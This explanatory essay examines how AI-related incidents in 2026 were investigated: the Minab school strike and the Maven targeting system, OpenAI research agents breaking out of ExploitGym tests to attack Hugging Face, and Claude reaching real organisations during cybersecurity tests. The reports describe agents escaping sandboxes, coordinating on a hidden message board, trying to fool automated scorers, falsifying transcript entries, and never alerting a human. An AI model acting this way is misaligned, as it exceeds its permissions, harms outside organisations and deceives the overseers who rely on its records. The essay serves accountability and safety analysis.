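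Much of the evidence is also still not public. The public copy of Sutskever's deposition skips from page 132 to page 166. It breaks off again just after Molo asks why the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman, and resumes at page 300.

A settlement could have kept even more of the evidence private. Musk tried to settle with Brockman days before the trial. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that Apple settled in a separate suit that Musk's side brought against Apple and OpenAI, and that the judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms.

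The delay also left gaps in the evidence. By October 2025 Sutskever thought it was "most likely" D'Angelo who had asked him for the memo, but he could not recall when, or exactly what D'Angelo had said. WilmerHale had interviewed Sutskever within four months of the dismissal, when he probably remembered more, but OpenAI has not published what he told the firm.

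## The Minab school strike, 2026: a disputed role for AI and no published findings

The main witnesses in the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal eventually testified publicly under oath in a lawsuit. Nothing similar has followed the missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and the records that would best explain the strike are classified.

Missiles hit the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. American forces used an AI-enabled system called Maven to help select that day's targets, and officials have told reporters that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November, and it does not appear to have done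 so by early December.

### What outsiders have established

On 7 March President Trump said the strike was "done by Iran". The next day Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available images and data, published an analysis of a video in which a Tomahawk cruise missile comes down beside the school. Weapons experts know of no party to the war other than the United States that has Tomahawks. Photographs of missile fragments from the site also show the name of an American manufacturer.

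The video and photographs came from Iranian media, so they need checking. Analysts matched the video's background to the area around the school, and the American military's own map of its first-day strikes included a point at Minab. On 5 March, two days before Trump blamed Iran, Reuters reported that two military personnel involved in the internal investigation believed American forces were probably responsible. They had little reason to say this if it was false. The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong, although the Pentagon has not formally accepted responsibility.

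The total of 156 deaths comes from Minab's prosecutor, who works for a government at war with the United States. But the April figure is lower than the "at least 175" that Iranian state media reported in March, and a government inflating the toll would be unlikely to revise it downwards. A teachers' union representative with separate sources in Minab had also told Time that at least 108 children were dead. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, cites a slightly higher count of children from Bloomberg. The difference may be three pupils whose remains searchers never found.

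The missiles seem to have hit where they were aimed. Researchers who studied satellite images told NPR that the blasts were precisely placed. The images can't show why someone aimed at the building. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on an American target list and that the military may have mistaken it for a military site, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

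Older images suggest how that mistake could have happened. In 2013 the building stood inside the walls of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By October 2016 a wall separated it from the rest of the compound, and it had its own entrances. A football pitch was visible by August 2017, and the school had a website. Recent images would have given an analyst good reason to suspect that the building was a school, but outsiders can't tell which images the analysts looked at.

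The sequence of strikes is less certain. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, worked partly with Sky News to time the attack from videos and witness accounts. It put the first strikes at about 11:22 a.m. and found that nine hit the area within a minute and a half. Two medics and a parent told Middle East Eye that a second strike on the school killed children who had taken shelter after the first. The mayor said there were three, but later investigations confirmed only two missile impacts on the school. Forensic Architecture also argued that American forces could have recognised their mistake before they struck the area again that afternoon, because Iranian outlets were reporting a strike on a girls' school from 1:47 p.m. (It taught boys as well.)

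In September the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that the attackers had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that they were hitting a civilian building. The satellite images support the conclusion that the school was the target. Recklessness is harder to support from outside, because it depends on what particular people knew, and the mission can't compel the United States to hand over its targeting records. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would need.

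### What Maven does

Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), describes the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, as analysing data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. It supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, the platform runs Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Public accounts do not establish whether Claude handled the file for the school or, if it did, which tasks it performed.

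A person is supposed to make the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools were helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate. Critics at a Washington hearing in September gave a similar warning (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

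American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. We can't tell from that rate how long anyone spent checking the Minab target, because many teams can work at once and planners had begun compiling targets before the war. According to Bloomberg's sources, Trump's request for an overwhelming opening attack left less time for that preparation.

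### The competing accounts

| Party | Position | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who spoke to the press | Outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI led to the strike | Some had access to the Pentagon's investigation |
| Palantir | There is no evidence that its software was at fault | Not publicly known |
| Anthropic | It does not know what role, if any, Claude had | Not how the military used Claude |

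The officials have the best access of any source, but none of their documents are public. Several newspapers have reported similar explanations, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because much of the reporting seems to draw on people who knew about the same investigation. The officials may also have their own interests. Someone who approved the target might prefer to blame the software, while someone who opposed cuts to civilian-protection staff might emphasise the cuts.

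Headlines have also gone further than the officials did. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the article summarises a Bloomberg report on an unreleased review and lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts alongside AI. It describes over-reliance as using the system for work that used to take human analysts hours. People were connecting the strike with automation long before that review leaked. In March, a Ukrainian drone developer called it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

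There are at least two accounts of the ignored warnings. CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had alerted users that the information about the target was out of date. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a human analyst's warning that went unheeded. The two accounts may describe the same warning. If the reports are right, the military had a chance to catch the error, so an AI mistake is at best an incomplete explanation.

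Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's position, which is compatible with much of what the officials say. Software can work as designed and still contribute to a disaster, for instance by passing on an old database entry faster than anyone can check it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". If Maven lacked a check that would have flagged the school, the customer could call that a defect even if Palantir considered it the customer's choice. As in the Dutch benefits scandal, the system and the policy around it may both have contributed. Palantir also has a commercial interest in how blame is assigned, and by November it was promoting its work on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

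Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said this use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. Amodei could know that the procedure requires a human decision, but without seeing how the military used Claude, Anthropic can't know whether anyone examined this target properly.

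Uber and Cruise held the data from their cars, so investigators could at least ask them for it. Anthropic doesn't have the logs, and its lack of knowledge isn't evidence for or against Claude's involvement. It also can't look for or fix a fault in any work the model did on this target unless the Pentagon tells it what happened.

The presence of AI alone proves little, since armed forces have made comparable mistakes without it. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 passengers, and O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. The claim that AI makes targeting safer also lacks support. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia, found that civilian harm had increased after the system's introduction, and found no evidence that the system had reduced harm. Such a comparison can inform decisions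 about buying these systems, but it can't show what caused a particular strike.

### The records that would settle it

Investigators can learn little from imagery, fragments and witnesses about how the school got onto the list and why it stayed there. The following records would help, if the military created and kept them.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The target's database entry, including past versions | When analysts first listed the building, how they described it and when anyone last checked it |
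| Maven's activity log for the site | Whether the software proposed the target, raised its priority or only displayed an existing entry |
| Prompts to Claude and its replies | Whether Claude assessed the site or summarised intelligence about it, and whether it left anything out |
| The log of warnings | What each warning said, who saw it and who dismissed it |
| Checks against the no-strike list of protected sites | Whether the school was on the list and whether anyone looked |
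| The target file as the approver saw it | Whether it gave the age of the images and the source of each claim |
| The approval log | Who approved the strike, when, and how long they had the file open |

The dates in the database entry may be the most important detail. In March the New York Times reported that the strike probably relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. If that is right, the original mistake may not have involved AI. Maven could still have contributed by moving the entry up the list, or by making it look so certain that nobody checked further. If the building first appeared as a target in Maven's output, the link to AI would be much more direct.

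After either discovery, investigators would still have to ask whether the strike would probably have happened without Maven. They could look for similar outdated entries that analysts had reviewed by hand and check how often those reviews caught the error. They could also rerun the same version of the software on the same data, if the military preserved both. A finding of "over-reliance" would need separate evidence, for example that an approver accepted Maven's description without opening the recent images. An approver who opened them and still took the building for a military site would have made a different mistake.

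### An investigation without a report

The Pentagon is investigating its own forces. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised a thorough investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* calls the investigation independent and says that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also relays CNN's report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Even if the investigators were independent of the units involved, the Pentagon still controls the classified evidence and the release of the report.

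The Pentagon's inquiry was in its final stages in June, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). At the start of July, Frankel's Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) still listed unanswered questions. Two weeks later, a group of senators demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

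In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers had reportedly told staff to hold them until at least 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. On 9 November, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. Both accounts could be true if the report was only waiting for a final signature.

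There are good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret, since a full log might reveal what American satellites can see or where an intelligence report came from. That justifies redacting the log before publication, but it would not justify timing a release around an election. The Pentagon could probably disclose how old the intelligence was, whether a warning appeared and whether Maven proposed the target, and still reveal little about its sensors.

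Hudson points out that after grave civilian harm, no rule requires the military to pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly for what happened. In May a government watchdog found that the military no longer had the staff or tools to comply with laws requiring a working policy on civilian casualties. In March, when the investigation had barely begun, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding.

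## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: several accounts and a six-day outside investigation

OpenAI held most of the evidence about a break-in that its AI agents committed in July 2026. Unlike the Pentagon, which has kept the Minab records to itself, OpenAI let three outside researchers study a large part of the evidence, on terms it largely set.

The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that they would not mask the models' abilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The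 others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with the safeguards on.

Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck found weaknesses in an internal service that supplied them with software. They used the service to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another on what investigators call a message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code, although no person had told them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

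Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. When they write that agents "believed" or "wanted" something, they are summarising what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the best source on what the company knew beforehand. Its narrative starts in May, but its table of events goes back to April.

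| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the software service, the first known case | Nothing recorded |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message asking other agents for help | Nothing recorded |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team sees an agent using the message board and going online without permission | Nothing recorded |
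| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocks out the service, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and blocks the weaknesses it has found |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests are still paused | OpenAI restarts them |
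| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | No response until 19 July |

Some of these warnings are clear only in hindsight. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the April file or the first message at the time, and investigators found them by searching old logs. But staff saw the activity in late May, the alert in June and the compromised service in July.

The June alert is the hardest to excuse. On 27 June, responders learned that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service to communicate and to get around network limits. Yet OpenAI wrote that when it repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance. OpenAI has not explained why the responders' findings had apparently not reached those leaders, or what the on-call staff knew when they gave their advice.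 It conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. If OpenAI had kept those tests paused, the July break-in would probably not have happened. A later test with the same models might have led to a similar break-in, unless OpenAI had used the pause to deal with the message board.

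OpenAI then took nine days to recognise the intruder as its own agents. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists that contact under 16 July, but OpenAI's report gives 17 July.

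OpenAI finally found the answer through a 19 July alert about a different problem, agents breaking further into its own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and they warned Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. It also told OpenAI that it had come across the address of OpenAI's software service in its own investigation.

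Each company had part of the answer. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the address, so it's unclear whether a fuller conversation on 17 July would have settled the matter three days earlier.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI ran the check itself and already knew what the agents had done. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

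### The order of disclosures

Hugging Face, the victim, published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company wrote that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely available model without safeguards. The model mainly responsible was in fact an unreleased one being tested.

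OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, a day after it found the evidence. Altman called the episode "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The early announcement left much unexplained, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023, was among those who pressed for more. Forlini (2026) reported on 24 July, in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, that she wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it".

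*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline on 27 July. A later Fortune article gives 29 July, which can't be right, because Willison (2026) linked to the timeline on 28 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so Hugging Face's second account was not wholly independent of the company whose agents had attacked it. The help made sense because only OpenAI could explain what had happened on its side.

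At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff described the message board and its origins in May. OpenAI's technical report and the report by Wijk and colleagues followed on 26 August.

### Three accounts of the same attack

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Mainly the intrusion itself, about two and a half days | 20 April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
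| Evidence held | More than 17,000 recorded actions on its own systems | Its logs, transcripts, training records and staff | About 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, all from OpenAI |
| Questions it answered | What the intruder did and reached | How the agents got out, what staff noticed, how training may have encouraged the behaviour | What the agents wrote to themselves and to one another |
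| Questions it left open | Why the agents attacked | Why staff let the test continue in June | How the behaviour arose, and whether OpenAI responded well |

News reports sometimes describe these boundaries imprecisely. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the outside researchers' period as 7 to 13 July, but their own report gives the period OpenAI set as 26 June to 13 July. Agents first took administrator control of the software service on 26 June.

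The two August reports mostly agree on the sequence of the attack. According to both, an agent shared working Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 a.m. UTC on 10 July, and agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers at about 4 p.m. the next day. But Wijk and colleagues wrote that the agent had found two credentials, while OpenAI counted 14. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

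OpenAI supplied the data for both reports, so their agreement on times is weaker corroboration than it looks. Hugging Face's logs are a better check on the sequence of events because OpenAI did not create them. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate "key findings", but its report doesn't list those findings.

### Stealing answers or studying the scorer?

The accounts differ on the agents' motive. According to OpenAI, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and attacked Hugging Face to find or steal them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

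To complete an exercise, an agent had to submit a piece of data called a flag to prove it had broken into a target program. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any exercise without solving it. If they had wanted only the flags, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face more than two days later.

But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. They concluded from it that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Many hoped that files at Hugging Face would show how this check worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

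To measure motives, the researchers used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or records.

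These figures are less precise than they look, because the researchers did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail and an agent might want another agent's records for either purpose. The sample also includes only agents that joined an attack already under way. The search for a way into Hugging Face began earlier, when the agent that had founded the board came across a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar exercises. That agent seems to have thought only that the dataset might be useful.

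The stolen material doesn't settle the question either. The agents downloaded private files from a related set of exercises, and those files could have held solutions, clues about scoring or both. Hugging Face could see the downloads but not the agents' reasoning.

Part of OpenAI's report supports the researchers' view. It describes agents trying to tamper with their records to hide their cheating from the scorer. Elsewhere, the report says that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July.

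On balance, curiosity about the scorer explains most of the attack better than a search for answers does, although many agents were probably after both. The difference matters for prevention because a developer can address answer-stealing by hiding the answers more carefully, but that would not stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to deceive whatever checks their work.

OpenAI could help to settle this by running the exercises again, telling the agents exactly how the scorer works, and checking whether they still look for a way into other companies' systems. The researchers could not run this test, which would have been the most informative one, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model, encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model.

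### What METR proposed and what OpenAI agreed to

On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted independent researchers to lead such investigations or at least review them in depth. They would establish

- which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards
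- how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together
- whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour
- whether the developer's planned repairs would deal with the causes.

METR also set out the access this would require. Investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they could also have a model trained without parts of that data to see whether it behaved differently. METR accepted that this could take months and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

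A day later, METR and Redwood agreed to a narrower inquiry. It had seven questions.

| Question | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | The research model, for internal use only, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve ExploitGym exercises by one specified route |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the board, looked for ways to cheat and then attacked Hugging Face |
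| How did they reason? | Many noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
| Did they collaborate? | Extensively, and some risked failing their own exercise to help others |
| Did ExploitGym contribute? | Yes, because impossible exercises pushed agents towards cheating |

The report gives little detail about the agents' instructions. It summarises what they were supposed to do but omits the specific prompt, which Forlini noted is also missing from OpenAI's report. To examine the agents' reasoning, the researchers looked for agents that had considered alerting a human. They found between three and six in the whole dataset, none of which alerted anyone.

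OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The question is fair, but it is the only one of the seven that directs attention to something other people had built. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route. OpenAI reported that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22%. If the lower estimate applies to the exercises as a whole, about 270 are impossible by the intended route, and models must have produced "correct" answers to about 70 of those by some other route. Either the estimate is too high or some past scores overstate what the models can do.

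The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

OpenAI answered some of these questions itself. It searched its training records and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the incident, and that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. These findings are fairly credible because they reflect badly on OpenAI. But one of its published charts covers only "some part of training" for one run, and no outside investigator has reported checking the data.

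OpenAI also tested whether its normal safeguards would have helped. It found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions OpenAI uses for the public. The report does not name the model tested, so readers can't tell whether the result applies to the research model that led the attack.

A METR report in May had documented 44 incidents at several major developers, The Decoder noted, and Anthropic has reported similar cases. The METR and Redwood researchers could not ask how often such incidents happened at OpenAI.

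### Six days at OpenAI

Outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. The outside researchers' understanding changed a lot between visits, mainly because OpenAI gave them more data.

The outside researchers began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts. OpenAI soon added about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Late on the last day, it handed over about 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most were fragments of files, and all the entries together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. In their first draft, the researchers said they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

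On 3 August the researchers asked for a broader set of records, but said they could go ahead without it if the report explained the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead, because collecting the rest would take much longer. During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers tested how much they were missing by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

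OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the earlier set, and the total came to about 1,300. On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, the researchers drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a particular agent, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity.

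By the usual statistical calculation, a result of 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true figure as low as about 94.5%, so the sample alone does not quite support "well over 95%". The test also covered only the main board. Agents communicated elsewhere too, though the researchers thought those places carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

Without the first completeness test, the researchers might have published a report based on less than a third of the evidence. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the records. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back twice, which it did after they had written down what their drafts could not establish.

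The researchers also had to reconstruct the timeline. The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. They estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The test mostly covered stretches where known times were close together.

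### Records that the agents had falsified

A transcript is normally the best evidence of what an AI agent did, but these agents had learned to falsify some entries so that they showed a different command or result from the real one. In one example, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead.

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All those they found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed at least one known case.

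The researchers gave several reasons for trusting the rest. An agent had to take visible steps before it could falsify anything. Agents described their plans openly in their reasoning, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had tried to falsify that reasoning. They would also have expected to find some moderately serious cases if large-scale falsification had occurred. These are good reasons, but a perfect falsification would leave no trace in the transcript. Investigators could compare the transcripts with Hugging Face's logs for actions on Hugging Face's servers.

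The two August reports seem to conflict. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Yet the researchers found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI meant a narrower kind of tampering. OpenAI had read the researchers' drafts before publishing its own report, so it had a chance to explain the difference.

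The inquiry covered events only up to 13 July, a week before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained much deeper control of its systems, including the power to change or delete messages. The researchers thought this had probably not affected their copy, because agents had little reason to delete messages and had failed when they tried earlier. But the researchers had no transcripts of the later break-in, so they could not examine the days when agents were best placed to alter the evidence.

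### Using a participant to analyse the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The three researchers could not read them all in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only part of it.

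The researchers caught some errors late and expect that others remain. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Its reasoning relied partly on other agents' approval of the change on the message board, which a human investigator would be unlikely to treat as permission because those agents were accomplices.

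GPT-5.6 Sol had a more direct conflict of interest, because agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed. This casts more doubt on the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans than on a count of messages, which people can check by other means. The deception finding depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having looked for examples and reported few.

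Hugging Face had also used AI to investigate, and said this let it do in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely available model it could run on its own computers. The METR and Redwood researchers ran into similar restrictions at OpenAI, which lifted them. The researchers therefore depended on the company they were investigating for both the evidence and the AI they used to analyze it.

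A model from another developer could have rechecked a sample of the work. OpenAI would have had to run that model on its own systems or let confidential transcripts leave them. The recheck would not have removed errors common to all such models, but it would have reduced the risk of bias in favor of models from the same developer.

### How independent was it?

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but to some degree it chose them, limited their questions and edited their report.

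METR's policy is not to accept payment for such work, and it had other funding: in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It did accept the credits, which paid for the analysis and gave it no income. But the researchers could not have processed the data in time without the credits, or if OpenAI had not raised the limits on their use.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text. It allowed the researchers to quote 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report to OpenAI, and they had to paraphrase others. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on several drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

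In return, the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work. They could also open the report with a statement about OpenAI's redactions, which says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers of a redacted report usually can't tell whether the gaps matter, so assurance from someone who saw the full version helps. But the statement can't cover evidence the researchers never saw or questions they had agreed not to ask.

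To their credit, Wijk and colleagues disclosed a subtler pressure in a footnote. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers worried that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this had influenced their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. The NTSB does not face this pressure because it can investigate without a company's invitation.

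The researchers called the exercise an "excellent precedent". That is mostly fair with regard to access. OpenAI gave outsiders access eight days after it admitted its role, while its own inquiry was still under way, and gave them more data when they showed they needed it. The exercise is a much weaker precedent for scope, because three people had six days to examine the actions of some 1,200 agents and could not examine the decisions of the company that ran them.

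Those decisions are now the largest gap in the record. OpenAI has changed its rules so that, after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue. OpenAI's August report said a review of how it responds to such incidents was still in progress. METR's president gave written testimony about the case to the US Senate in September. None of the three accounts explains who made the June decision or why it seemed reasonable at the time.

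## Anthropic's unauthorised-access incidents, 2026: a company searches its own records

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It wanted to know whether its model, Claude, had ever reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. It stopped all such tests that day and identified three cases the next day.

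Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports on a search of 141,006 test runs. Across six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time of publication, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, those break-ins might never have been discovered.

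By 9 September, when Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had found a fourth case and withdrawn much of its July explanation of the first three.

### Four cases in one partner's tests

In each case Claude was doing the same kind of exercise as OpenAI's agents, which was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the environments. The instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without some of the safeguards on Anthropic's public products.

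| Version of Claude | Runs | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied its users' data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious code that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
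| An internal research model | 1 | Broke into outside systems after its own target had shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | The run used up its budget |

The description of the harm also changed. In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The September assessment adds that the model changed records and apparently deleted a user's account. The affected company's database logs could confirm this, but Anthropic has not named the company.

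The fourth case, a missed warning, dates from January 2026, at least two months before the others. The model had accidentally made its exercise impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. It then reached the internet by the same route that the research model later used. If someone had asked why the model kept trying to quit, Anthropic might have found the open connection before the later cases. The warning is clearer in hindsight, since a single odd run does not stand out unless someone is watching. But the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed their logs more thoroughly.

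### What the first search missed

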